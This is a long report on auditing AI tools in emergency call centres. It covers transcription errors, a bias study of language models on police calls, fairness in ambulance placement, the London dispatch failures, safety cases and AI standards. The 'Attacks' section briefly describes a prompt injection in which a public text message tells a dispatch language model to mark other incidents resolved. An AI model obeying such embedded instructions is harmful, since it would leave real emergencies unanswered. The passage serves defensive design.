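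A low word error rate can also hide the errors that matter. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) reports tests on 480 recordings of conversations between emergency medical technicians and bystanders. Some systems transcribed most words correctly but got many of the symptoms wrong. An auditor should score addresses, symptoms and phrases such as "not breathing" separately.

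Audits need to test separately for errors that affect disabled people. Neither Metzger and colleagues nor Ginjala and colleagues tested people with speech impairments. A stroke can slur a person's speech, so software that struggles with slurred speech may fail because of the symptom it should detect. Deaf callers may write instead of speaking, and translation software can then introduce errors. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a visit to a 911 center that serves a city of 900,000 and uses machine translation for text messages. The supplier had given the staff no evaluation data, nobody was measuring whether the tool worked, and no human translator checked its output, even afterwards.

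### Eleven language models on police calls

An accurate transcript can still lead to unequal treatment if the model reacts to who is involved. In May 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested this with 15 pairs of invented 911 calls, five pairs each for religious appearance, gender and race. The calls in a pair differed in one detail. In the religious pairs, one call mentioned a turban, a hijab, a kufi or a Muslim name and the other did not. In the race pairs, one caller described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. The gender pairs swapped a man for a woman. The test then worked as follows:

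1. The researchers added an opening and a closing remark, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", and used the same remarks for both calls in the pair.
2. They told a language model to give the call one of five priority levels, based only on what had happened. The levels came from a dispatch script used across the United States, and ran from OMEGA, which needs no officer, to ECHO, for rare and extreme dangers. DELTA, one below ECHO, covers violence in progress.
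3. They ran each version 30 times on each of 11 models, in English and in Mandarin. This gave 15 × 2 × 11 × 2 × 30 = 19,800 outputs.
4. They scored the levels from 1 to 5 and subtracted one version's average from the other's. A difference of 0.2 is what one would see if the detail moved the call by one level in a fifth of the runs.

The average size of the difference, ignoring its direction, was:

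| | English | Mandarin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

Gender bias was about twice as high in Mandarin as in English, while racial bias was about twice as high in English, so testing in only one language would have understated one of these biases. The models also differed, from 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

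The direction of the bias was less predictable than its size. When a man left a backpack in a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English. When a man with a backpack loitered near a monument, similar signs lowered it by 0.233, mostly because of a few models. Calls about someone being followed home got a higher priority if the victim was a woman and, in English, a lower one if the caller said the follower was Black. Bias in either direction can do harm, because a higher priority sends armed officers sooner to a person who may be innocent and a lower one makes a frightened caller wait longer.

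Nearly all the bias appeared in nine of the 15 scenarios. The average difference was 0.207 in those nine and 0.015 in the other six, which described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight. All 34 combinations of model, scenario and language with a difference of at least half a level came from the nine. Guey and colleagues conclude that bias appears mainly when the severity of a call is ambiguous.

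This is plausible, because the instructions nearly determine the answer for violence in progress and leave more room for judgment elsewhere. Human dispatchers also find the other calls harder. In a study of 515,155 police calls that Guey and colleagues cite, they classified 93% of in-progress calls accurately and 83% of the rest. But the researchers seem to have divided the scenarios after seeing the results, and the nine they treated as ambiguous include a woman asking for directions, which they had given as an example of the lowest level. The split is therefore closer to violence in progress against everything else than to clear against ambiguous. Equal treatment was also not always correct. The researchers report that every model rated the violent calls DELTA, although they had given a hostage situation as an example of ECHO.

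The 19,800 outputs also provide much less evidence than that many independent outputs would. There were only ten pairs of opening and closing remarks, so each set of 30 runs was ten texts sent three times. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely word each time, so the repeats add almost nothing. Their significance tests for individual models treat the 30 runs as independent, which makes the p-values too low. For generalising to other calls, the sample size is 15 scenarios, with three outside the violent group in each category. Three extreme results on the monument call, two from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one from DeepSeek, account for about a quarter of the total for religious appearance. Without them, that category's average would be about 0.15, still the highest of the three.

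In the race and religion pairs, one call describes the suspect and the other does not, so some of the effect may come from having any description at all. Adding a third version with a White suspect would separate this from the effect of the suspect's race or religion.

Scripted text also leaves out most of what happens on a call. A call-taker can ask whether the man with the backpack seemed to be waiting for someone, and the answer may remove the ambiguity. But a live system might also respond to the caller's accent or to transcription errors, which the scripts exclude. The test shows that details in the scripts can change a model's answer, but not how often they would in a working emergency call centre. Before buying a system, a service can still run the test with its own instructions, languages and most ambiguous past calls.

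### Which district waits longer

An allocation model usually does harm by lengthening waits in certain places. Suppose district A has 8,000 calls a year and an average response time of 8 minutes, while district B has 2,000 calls and an average of 11 minutes. A new plan moves an ambulance, so A's average falls to 7.2 minutes and B's rises to 12. The city's average falls from 8.6 minutes to 8.16, and the service can truthfully announce faster responses, even though callers in B, who already waited longer, now wait another minute. In her article for DRJ, the paramedic Emily James imagines a county where nobody flags such a result because nobody is required to check for it.

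Now suppose a planner finds a third option:

| Plan | District A | District B | City average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 8.0 min | 11.0 min | 8.60 min | 3.0 min |
| New | 7.2 min | 12.0 min | 8.16 min | 4.8 min |
| Third | 8.3 min | 9.5 min | 8.54 min | 1.2 min |

Which plan is best depends on the rule:

- **Lowest average.** The new plan wins. Callers in A save 6,400 minutes a year between them and callers in B lose 2,000, and this rule counts every minute equally. The current plan would beat it only if a minute in B counted for more than 3.2 times a minute in A.
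- **A maximum wait.** The limit decides the winner. If no district may average more than 12 minutes, all three plans pass and the new one has the lowest average. If the limit is 11, the new plan fails and the third wins.
- **Priority to the worst served.** The third plan wins, because its slower district waits 9.5 minutes.

Services often aim to reach a set share of calls within a maximum wait, such as 90% within 15 minutes. A city with these two districts could meet that target even if half the callers in B waited longer than 15 minutes, because their calls would make up only 10% of the city's total. The auditor should check the target in each district as well as across the city.

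A rule that only minimises the gap in waiting times between groups is risky because it can make every group wait longer. *Structural Ethical Infeasibility in AI-Enabled Infrastructure Systems* (2026) uses an invented city with eight zones and three ambulance depots. Sending each ambulance from the nearest depot left a gap of 2.35 minutes between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups. A plan that met a two-minute limit on the gap cut it to 1.78 minutes, but the average wait rose for every group, by 0.79 minutes for the majority group, 0.23 for Black residents and 0.27 for Hispanic residents.

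In the same city, two zones were 9 and 11 minutes from the nearest depot, so none of the 6,561 possible assignments of zones to depots could meet an eight-minute limit. Better software could not have helped those residents. Adding a well-placed fourth depot met the limit and also cut the city's average. An auditor who finds a slow district should therefore check whether any plan could serve it in time with the existing stations.

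Real services face the same choice of rule. In *Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning*, Jagtenberg, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021) calculated each resident's chance that a helicopter would arrive within 45 minutes, then looked for the best places for eight bases. Maximising the average chance left 13 of the 428 municipalities, in the far north, with no chance. The researchers then tried a formula with a setting for how much the planner dislikes inequality. When the setting is 0, the formula uses the plain average, and as the setting approaches 1, the formula behaves like multiplying everyone's chances together. If two people have chances of 90% and 10%, the average is 50% but the product is only 9%. Giving both 45% lowers the average but raises the product to about 20%. With the setting at 0.5, 12 municipalities had no chance, and at 0.7 only one did.

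The choice of rule mattered less when Norway had more bases. When Jagtenberg and colleagues asked how best to move one or two of the country's 12 bases, the average and a strongly inequality-averse formula produced the same answer. Even where the rules produce different answers, giving up a small amount of coverage can greatly improve fairness. *Fairness or efficiency* (2022) found this for a German ambulance provider, whether the researchers measured fairness by the worst-served area or by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.

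These measures are still uncommon. Zahorka, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, reviewed 183 publications on ambulance planning from 2010 to 2024 and found that response time was the main measure of success and equity was much less prominent. Even equal response times might be unfair if some areas have greater needs. *Geographical alignment of prehospital critical care services with population need* found that specialist teams in three ambulance services were generally not closest to the neighbourhoods with the highest risk of cardiac arrest or the most deprivation.

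### When nobody records the caller's group

Call-takers rarely ask about ethnicity or disability, and should not delay an ambulance to do so. The caller may also not be the patient. A service that lacks this data must still check for bias, as the UK's Bridges judgment on police face recognition made clear, and it can do so in several ways.

An auditor can run paired tests without records about real callers. People with different accents or with impaired speech record the same emergencies, and the auditor plays the recordings through the whole system, with line noise and silences added. These tests can show that the system treats people differently, but not how many callers this affects.

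The centre's files may hold some clues, such as whether it used an interpreter, whether the caller sent a text, and where the call came from. Location lets the auditor compare areas using census data. Researchers at Rutgers University made such a comparison using 1930s maps on which a US federal agency had graded neighbourhoods for mortgage risk, often marking down Black areas, a practice known as redlining. They estimated drive times from 42,472 ambulance stations. In the lowest-graded areas, 7.06% of residents lived beyond a five-minute response, compared with 4.36% in the highest-graded, according to Rutgers' *In Once-Redlined City Neighborhoods, Ambulances Still Lag Behind*. These times are modelled, so a service would want to repeat the comparison with its own response records.

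Comparisons between areas are weaker evidence about individuals. Suppose a model misses 12% of emergencies in a district where 60% of callers belong to a minority, and 8% in one where 20% do. The miss rate could be 16% for the minority and 6% for everyone else in both districts. Or everyone within a district could face the same rate, with poor phone reception raising it in the first. The remedy would be to change the model in the first case and improve the phone network in the second.

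To tell these apart, the auditor needs information about individual patients. Hospitals often record ethnicity, language and disability, so an independent team could link a sample of calls to hospital records, count the errors for each group, and give the service only the totals. The team should also search death records to find patients who died without reaching a hospital.

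## What happens when it fails, is attacked or is updated?

An accurate and fair model can still endanger callers if it stops working on a busy night, if somebody feeds it false information, or if an update changes what it does. Auditors therefore also have to examine the service around the model, including the phones, the vehicle trackers and what staff do when the screens freeze. The best-documented failure happened in London in 1992 and involved no machine learning.

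### London, October 1992

In the early 1990s the London Ambulance Service took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day and handled them on paper. Call-takers filled in forms, a conveyor belt carried them across the control room, and an allocator for each part of the city chose an ambulance. *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) describes the computer system planned to replace this process. The software would track every ambulance and propose the nearest free one. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could send it immediately. An allocator would step in only when no ambulance was that close.

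The proposals relied on each ambulance's recorded location and availability, which were often wrong. Radio signals failed in some places. Crews pressed their status buttons late, in the wrong order or not at all, and sometimes took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Until October 1992, an error in a formula made the software skip every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

Managers had told suppliers that the launch date of 8 January 1992 was non-negotiable. They missed it, then introduced the system in pieces while programmers kept changing it, so nobody tested the whole system under a full load. In March the service's systems manager wrote in a report that the communications network still needed a full-load test, but the report never reached the board. On the eventual launch day, 81 known faults remained, two of them severe by the service's own definition.

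At 7 am on 26 October the service switched to full automation across the city. It had rearranged the control room, removed the paper backup and told staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed. The failure then built up in a chain:

1. As the morning got busier, the software had the wrong position or status for more and more ambulances, and staff could no longer easily correct it.
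2. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free.
3. Each inconsistency produced a warning message. Unanswered messages produced more messages, the system slowed down, and older messages scrolled off the screen.
4. People who were still waiting called again. The average time to answer the phone peaked at about 10 minutes.
5. Frustrated crews probably pressed the wrong buttons more often, which made the information worse.

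At one point staff cleared the message queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

The service carried fewer patients than usual on both days of the failure, so a surge in emergencies did not cause it. The inquiry concluded that the system had not failed in a technical sense and that "overall the system did what it had been designed to do". The failure was mainly one of validation, because the design needed near-perfect information, which London did not have.

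On the afternoon of 27 October, staff returned to a partly manual method, in which they typed in calls, printed them and chose the ambulances themselves. This worked until shortly after 2 am on 4 November, when the system locked up. The server had run out of memory because, three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little memory every time staff sent an ambulance. The backup server did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers the service had added as a stopgap. Staff listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had not lost any calls, then went back to paper.

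It is unclear how many people the failure harmed. A union official quoted by The Independent said that as many as 20 might have died, but the inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

### How London replaced it

Paper-based systems were not safe either. McGrath's *The Golden Circle*, a study based on 43 interviews and about 50 hours in the control room, describes the death of Nasima Begum in June 1994. She was 11, had a kidney condition, and waited 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second public inquiry blamed weak management, poor staffing arrangements and a near-total lack of modern technology.

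The 1993 inquiry had recommended introducing any new system in steps, with automatic allocation last. The new managers followed this advice, and their system recorded calls and looked up addresses while people continued to choose the ambulances. Control-room staff tried out prototypes and asked for changes. The launch slipped from September 1995 to early 1996, but this time the system worked. The share of calls reached within 8 minutes rose from an average of 16% in 1995 to 36% in the last quarter of 1996, and the share reached within 14 minutes rose from 74% to 91%. The software doesn't account for all of this improvement, since the service had also received extra money and begun other reforms. Fitzgerald and Russo (2005), in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, cite thorough testing and a timetable that depended on whether users accepted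 the system as reasons for its success.

Fifteen years later the service repeated some of its old mistakes. In June 2011 it tried to switch to a newer system and had to go back to paper until it could restart the old one. According to Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012), an investigation found that testing had missed critical configuration problems and that there were no procedures for a critical failure. One patient whose call was affected by the delays died, though investigators could not determine whether a faster response would have helped. The service tested the new system on real emergency calls three times before launching it in March 2012.

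### Hazards, surges and fallbacks

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out what could go wrong at each step of a call, how staff would notice, and what would happen to the caller. They often prompt themselves with guide words such as "late" or "missing". In slides on adapting these methods to AI, Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" (HSE, 2025). For a tool that suggests call priorities, misinterpretation might mean transcribing "he can't breathe" as "he can breathe". According to a Hazards Forum workshop summary, a system can be hazardous while working exactly as intended, so the analysis should also cover cases in which nothing breaks.

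The analysis should lead to tests, starting with a surge in calls. Suppose a centre's 20 call-takers spend three minutes on each call, so they can handle 400 an hour. If a new prompt adds 15 seconds to each call, capacity falls to 369. Nobody notices at 250 calls an hour, but after an hour with 390 calls, about 20 callers are still waiting. A good surge test replays the busiest hour on record, then simulates a busier one, with all the software switched on.

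The test should include duplicate calls, because dozens of people may report the same crash. New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate crash calls when no call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). An auditor would want to simulate two crashes a few hundred metres apart, since the tool could mistake the second for a duplicate and leave its victims without help.

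Next, the auditor should corrupt the inputs one at a time, for example by freezing the vehicle positions or cutting off the transcript mid-sentence. The London inquiry thought testers could have scripted such errors, but found no sign that they had. When an input is missing, the screen should clearly show that the tool is not working, so that the lack of an alert does not falsely reassure call-takers.

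Staff need a manual fallback that they have practised under pressure. London Ambulance Service's dispatch software stopped working soon after midnight on New Year's Day 2017. The service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the fault to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had prevented a database from emptying its recycle bin properly. The service usually gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 am, but more than 2,500 on New Year's Day. Staff had regular training in the paper fallback, but it could not keep up. Neighbouring ambulance services were too busy to help much, so other emergency services answered 494 calls. The software was running again within 90 minutes, but a full recovery took another four hours, partly because staff had to enter the paper records. The outage may have delayed treatment for one patient who died.

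In April 2017 the same service switched to paper overnight for planned maintenance. The update failed, so engineers restored the previous version and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 pm, with no measurable delays. Staff would therefore have learned little from a rehearsal on a quiet night about how well paper would work on New Year's Day. Rehearsals should include busy periods, as far as is safe, and the return to normal working.

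A fallback also has to survive whatever disabled the main system. In October 2026 the dispatch centre in Oakland, California, lost its phone lines, internet and dispatch software and had to reroute calls, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026). A backup that relied on the same internet connection would have failed too.

### Attacks

Emergency call centres have long received false calls, including hoaxes meant to send armed police to somebody's home. Cheap synthetic voices make it easier to place many false calls at once, to tie up call-takers or draw crews away from a real target. The auditor can simulate such an attack and check whether real callers still get through. A filter that rejects suspicious calls needs its own accuracy test, because it may mistake a frightened person with a bad connection for a fake caller.

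People may also manipulate the system in subtler ways, such as by learning which phrases bring an ambulance sooner and using them for minor problems. If a language model reads text messages from the public, a sender can include instructions to mark every other open incident as resolved. The best protection is to limit what the model can do. A model that can only suggest a priority for the current incident can't close other incidents, whatever the message contains.

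Intruders might steal call records, change a threshold or add false cases to the training data, which HSE lists as a separate failure mode. Security testers should try to break in through both the supplier's remote access and the centre's own network. They should also check whether anybody would notice a small change to a setting, since a tool that wrongly lowers the priority of a few calls a day would be harder to spot than one that has stopped working.

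### A safety case

In April 1992 the London service's chief executive reported that there was no evidence that the full software would be unreliable. The inquiry responded that a system like this needs positive evidence that it will work. One way to present that evidence is a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its setting.

In this invented example, the main claim is that version 4.1 of a tool that suggests call priorities is acceptably safe for medical calls in English at one centre, where a trained call-taker makes the decision. The service defines "acceptably safe" as meaning that no more than 1% of urgent calls end up with too low a priority after a wrong suggestion, and that calls continue without dangerous delay if the tool stops.

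| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely suggests too low a priority | In shadow mode, it did so for 4% of urgent calls | Too few calls of a dangerous type |
| Call-takers correct most of these errors | In an exercise with planted errors, they corrected 85% | Real errors are harder to spot |
| The centre can work without the tool | Staff coped when managers switched it off on a busy shift | New staff have never practised this |
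| The tool stays as tested | The contract fixes the version, and the centre monitors results | The callers or the call-taking script change |

If the centre takes 10,000 urgent calls a year, the tool suggests too low a priority for 400 of them. Call-takers correct 340 and miss 60, or 0.6%, which is within the limit. But this calculation assumes they are as good at spotting the tool's real errors as the planted ones. If the tool tends to fail when a caller is faint or hard to understand, call-takers will struggle with the same calls. If they correct only half of the errors, 200 urgent calls get too low a priority, which is twice the limit. HSE's slides likewise call for checks that layers of protection are independent. The centre could estimate the correction rate more accurately by using the tool's real errors from shadow mode in the exercise.

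*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) argues for combining technical evidence with evidence about people and organisations, as this example does. A safety case can still be misleading because the people writing it usually want the system approved, so somebody outside the project should fill in the right-hand column.

In Wales, researchers planned to adapt Corti's cardiac arrest model for the ambulance service. Their aims were to learn what staff and others thought about the tool's safety and to build a safety case for it (Sujan, 2022). According to the University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, the team interviewed healthcare staff to define the conditions in which the tool would operate and what it had to do to be safe there. Getting the evidence was harder. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees,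 Holding and Sujan, 2023) reports that the rules on sharing data to test an AI system's safety were complex and still changing, which left developers, health services and regulators unsure what the law required.

### The NHS clinical safety standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) divides this work between two standards. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both require a clinical risk assessment, a hazard log and a safety case report. The manufacturer must also appoint a clinical safety officer. This division makes sense because the manufacturer knows the software and the ambulance service knows its staff, callers and fallback. But it can leave problems that neither handles. After the 2017 outage, one recommendation was that the London service and its supplier agree how to monitor the system's resources and put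 the service's needs in the contract.

The current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" these versions, which generally means that the bodies must consider the standards and need a good reason to depart from them. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* overstates this duty by telling developers that following the standards is a legal requirement. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

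The standards need revising for AI. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, participants called AI a critical gap, wanted stronger monitoring after launch, and thought compliance checks were too weak. A consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Police and fire control rooms fall outside both standards.

### Updates and drift

A safety case applies to one version in one setting. During the 1992 project, London's supplier often changed the software at a user's request without telling the project group, so earlier test results no longer applied. A contract should fix the version of everything that affects the output, including any language model the supplier rents from another company, and require notice of each change. How much testing to repeat depends on the change:

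| Change | Minimum check before live use |
|---|---|
| Retrained model, new instructions or new threshold | Accuracy test on recent local calls, then shadow mode |
| New speech recogniser | Transcription test by accent and language, then the accuracy test |
| Security patch or database upgrade | Recorded calls with known results, a load test and a rehearsed way to undo the change |
| New call script, phone system or vehicle tracker | Check of every input the model receives, then shadow mode |

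Installing a security patch quickly is risky, but so is waiting months. The centre can check the patch overnight against a fixed set of recorded calls, and undo it if something goes wrong. Even a careful test may miss a fault that develops slowly. The 1992 programming error took three weeks to crash the system, and the 2017 fault took 18 months, so the centre has to monitor memory, storage and response times continuously.

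It also has to watch for drift. At a centre with 100,000 calls a year, the cardiac arrest model in the earlier example raises about 73 alerts a week, and the number would usually vary between about 57 and 90 by chance alone. If a broken transcript feed halved the alerts, the centre would notice within a week. But if the model's sensitivity fell from 85% to 75%, there would be only about two fewer alerts a week, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Missed arrests would rise from about three a week to five, which would take a month or more of confirmed outcomes to detect. Counting alerts is therefore a good way to detect a breakdown but not a gradual decline, so the centre has to keep collecting outcomes for as long as it uses the model.

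### Logs and incident reports

When a call goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the call-taker saw. The log should hold the recording, the transcript at each moment, the model's version and settings, its output and when that output appeared on screen, what the call-taker did next, and what the crew found. It should also show when the tool was unavailable. Paper records need to fit into the same log. After the 2017 outage, reviewers recommended putting the paper form's own number in the call log, because adding a computer number later could link the wrong calls. They also recommended recording cancellation times so that investigators could measure delays.

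Staff should report near misses as well as harm, and the supplier should tell its other customers about faults. The London service had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, eight of them with no reported effect on the service. Each outage was a chance to find out whether the fallback would cope in worse conditions.

### Sampled review in Long Beach

Many problems never lead to a report, so centres also review a sample of calls. Long Beach, California, receives about 600,000 calls to 911 a year. *Long Beach to use new AI program to review 911 dispatch calls* (Buono, 2026) reports that the national norm is to review at least 2% of calls, which would be 12,000 a year in Long Beach. In February 2026 the city was piloting CommsCoach AI, software that scores every call on the dispatcher's professionalism, tone, follow-up questions and judgement. Supervisors review the calls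 it flags. The supplier, GovWorx, says about 250 other centres use it.

A random 2% sample measures common errors well but can miss rare ones. If dispatchers make some mistake on 5% of calls, 12,000 reviews will estimate that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. A fault that affects one call in 10,000 would affect 60 calls a year in Long Beach, and there is a 30% chance that the sample would include none of them. If it included one, reviewers would probably mistake it for an isolated error.

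Software that checks every call could find all 60, but only if it can detect the fault. Its scores would need to agree with those of experienced reviewers, including on calls with strong accents or background noise. The scores also count towards dispatchers' evaluations, so a biased measure of tone could harm staff. If a centre used such software to check an AI triage tool, the two should not share a speech recogniser, because a misheard word could cause errors in both.

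The software's misses are the hardest thing to establish, and supervisors will never find them if they hear only flagged calls. Suppose the software flags 12,000 of a year's 600,000 calls and supervisors also check a random 3,000 of the rest. If they find no serious errors, the true rate among unflagged calls could still be as high as 0.1%, or nearly 600 calls a year. Getting that limit below 60 would take about 30,000 reviews, more than twice the number the 2% norm requires. An additional test that takes less work is to insert recordings with known mistakes and count how many the software flags, though staged mistakes may be easier to detect than real ones.

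## Which technical standards exist, and what do they certify?

Few fire or ambulance services have the staff to run all these tests, so a chief may hope to buy software with a certificate that covers them. A standard is a published set of requirements or guidance agreed by a committee of experts. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a product or organisation meets a standard's requirements, so a standard that contains only guidance cannot lead to one. Some certificates that AI suppliers advertise cover the company, not its software.

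### Standards for organisations

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certified organisation has to assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, monitor results, audit itself and correct problems.

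This certificate shows a fire chief that an outside assessor has checked a supplier's procedures, but not how often the supplier's software is wrong. If one supplier's model for detecting cardiac arrest missed 15% of cases and another's missed 40%, both suppliers could still hold the certificate, provided each set a target, measured its results and followed its own procedures for handling them. The chief should also check the certificate's scope, because it may not cover the product on offer.

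Sound procedures are still worth having. In London in 1992, a warning that the communications network needed a full-load test never reached the ambulance service's board. A good management system should provide a way for such warnings to get there. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it, so a large ambulance service could seek certification itself.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments, including how to record a system's intended uses, the people it could affect, and the likely benefits and harms to them. It contains no requirements, so suppliers cannot be certified to it. A service could still use it to write a better assessment than Seattle's, which concentrated on personal data and left out the 911 prompts.

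ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to organizations that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for management system certifiers by setting requirements for what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. If a certifier is accredited to the standard, an agency chief can be more confident that its auditors understood what they were auditing. However, the standard does not require them to test the software on emergency calls.

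### Standards for the software

ISO/IEC 25059 defines a set of qualities for AI systems, including functional correctness (whether the system gives correct results), robustness, transparency, and how easily a person can step in. ISO published it in 2023. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed it as under development in July 2026 because it was being revised. A chief could use the standard's terms to write a clearer contract, but a supplier's use of them does not show that its product has enough of any of these qualities.

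The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing, including verification, validation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Portail Qualité also listed this series as under development. Once the series is complete, suppliers that follow it will be able to show that they tested their software in a recognised way. The chief will still need to see the results and know whether the test calls resembled local ones.

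ISO/IEC 26582, the standard closest to the certificate a chief might imagine, was only a proposal in early 2026. It would set requirements for assessing an AI system's functional correctness, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). National members had until 29 April to vote on whether to start the project. Certification would still depend on what counts as a correct result, so an assessor could certify a model that had learned past call-takers' mistakes if their decisions were treated as correct.

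Some narrower projects would help with particular tests. ISO/IEC 23282 sets rules for choosing, calculating and interpreting quality measures for software that processes language. If two suppliers of transcription software followed the same rules, their error rates would be easier to compare. The emergency service would still have to supply recordings of its own callers and decide how many misheard addresses it could accept.

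ETUC also lists a proposed specification on bias for health organisations that buy and monitor AI. It would apply to software used to allocate care, and would cover bad labels and bias from how an organisation deploys the software. An ambulance service could probably use much of it.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. The "measure" function includes steps that are right for a dispatch tool. An organisation should show that the system performs well in conditions like those where it will be used, document the limits of that evidence, and involve people who did not build the system in assessing it.

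The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone for following it. A supplier that calls its product "aligned with NIST" may have tested it thoroughly or may only have completed paperwork, so a chief should ask for the test reports produced under the framework's "measure" function. NIST added a profile for generative AI, such as language models, in July 2024.

In 2025, NIST published an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), hoping that standards bodies would develop it further. NIST also tests suppliers' face recognition algorithms itself, using the same sets of photographs for each, and publishes the error rates, including differences between demographic groups. Around 2019 and 2020, it scored speech recognisers in its OpenSAT evaluations on simulated emergency-responder conversations recorded with background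 noise.

OpenSAT showed that a shared test is possible for part of this field. However, it compared systems without setting a pass mark, and it used speech between people during a response, which sounds different from a frightened caller on a bad line. A test for emergency call triage systems, similar to those for face recognition, would be much more useful to a chief than another management certificate, but there is no public sign of one.

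### The European standards

The European Union's AI Act treats AI used for emergency call triage and dispatch as high-risk. At the EU's request, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, is writing standards to support the Act. A standard becomes "harmonised", which gives it a special legal status, when the European Commission has requested it, reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

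The standards are late. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then made a second request in 2025 with a deadline of August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary shortcut. If a draft did well enough in the public enquiry, when national members vote and anyone can comment, the two bodies would skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version.

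EN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft to reach the enquiry stage. ETUC reports that the enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too little support for the draft to pass. CEN and CENELEC revised it and published it in July. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

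No other standard in the set appears to have been published by early December 2026:

| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent to enquiry May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent to enquiry May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, sent to enquiry May 2026 |
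| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft, German edition dated November 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft, German edition dated January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened August 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Under development July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development July 2026 |

EN 18286, the one finished standard, resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in that it concerns the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. CEN and CENELEC were also considering ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC explains that they do not intend it to be harmonised, because EN 18286 was written to cover the Act's requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights. A chief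 could learn from conformity with EN 18286 that a provider has procedures designed for the Act, but would still have to find out separately whether the software recognises strokes.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) deals more directly with harm to callers. It requires a provider to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and reduce the risk. Its chapter on testing covers test plans and tests in real-world conditions. The draft also requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

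This leaves the provider to make a choice that a public body should make. A service can make the choice itself by writing its own limits into the contract, but it would have to do so before the provider finishes its risk assessment, because a limit agreed later might require a different model.

The accuracy standard matters most to an auditor and is among the furthest behind. In February 2026, JTC 21 had a draft on accuracy and robustness that was almost ready for the Commission to review. The committee then rearranged the series and made accuracy a separate fourth part. In Germany, the project for that part opened on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the national standards institute. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the part's scope as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy" in any sector.

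A standard that covers both hiring software and ambulance dispatch is unlikely to set a maximum miss rate for strokes. It could usefully require providers to state how they measured accuracy and on which cases. Readers looking for this standard may need to check the part number, because the German listing for part 2 (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*) still has "accuracy and robustness" in its title, although its abstract now describes transparency.

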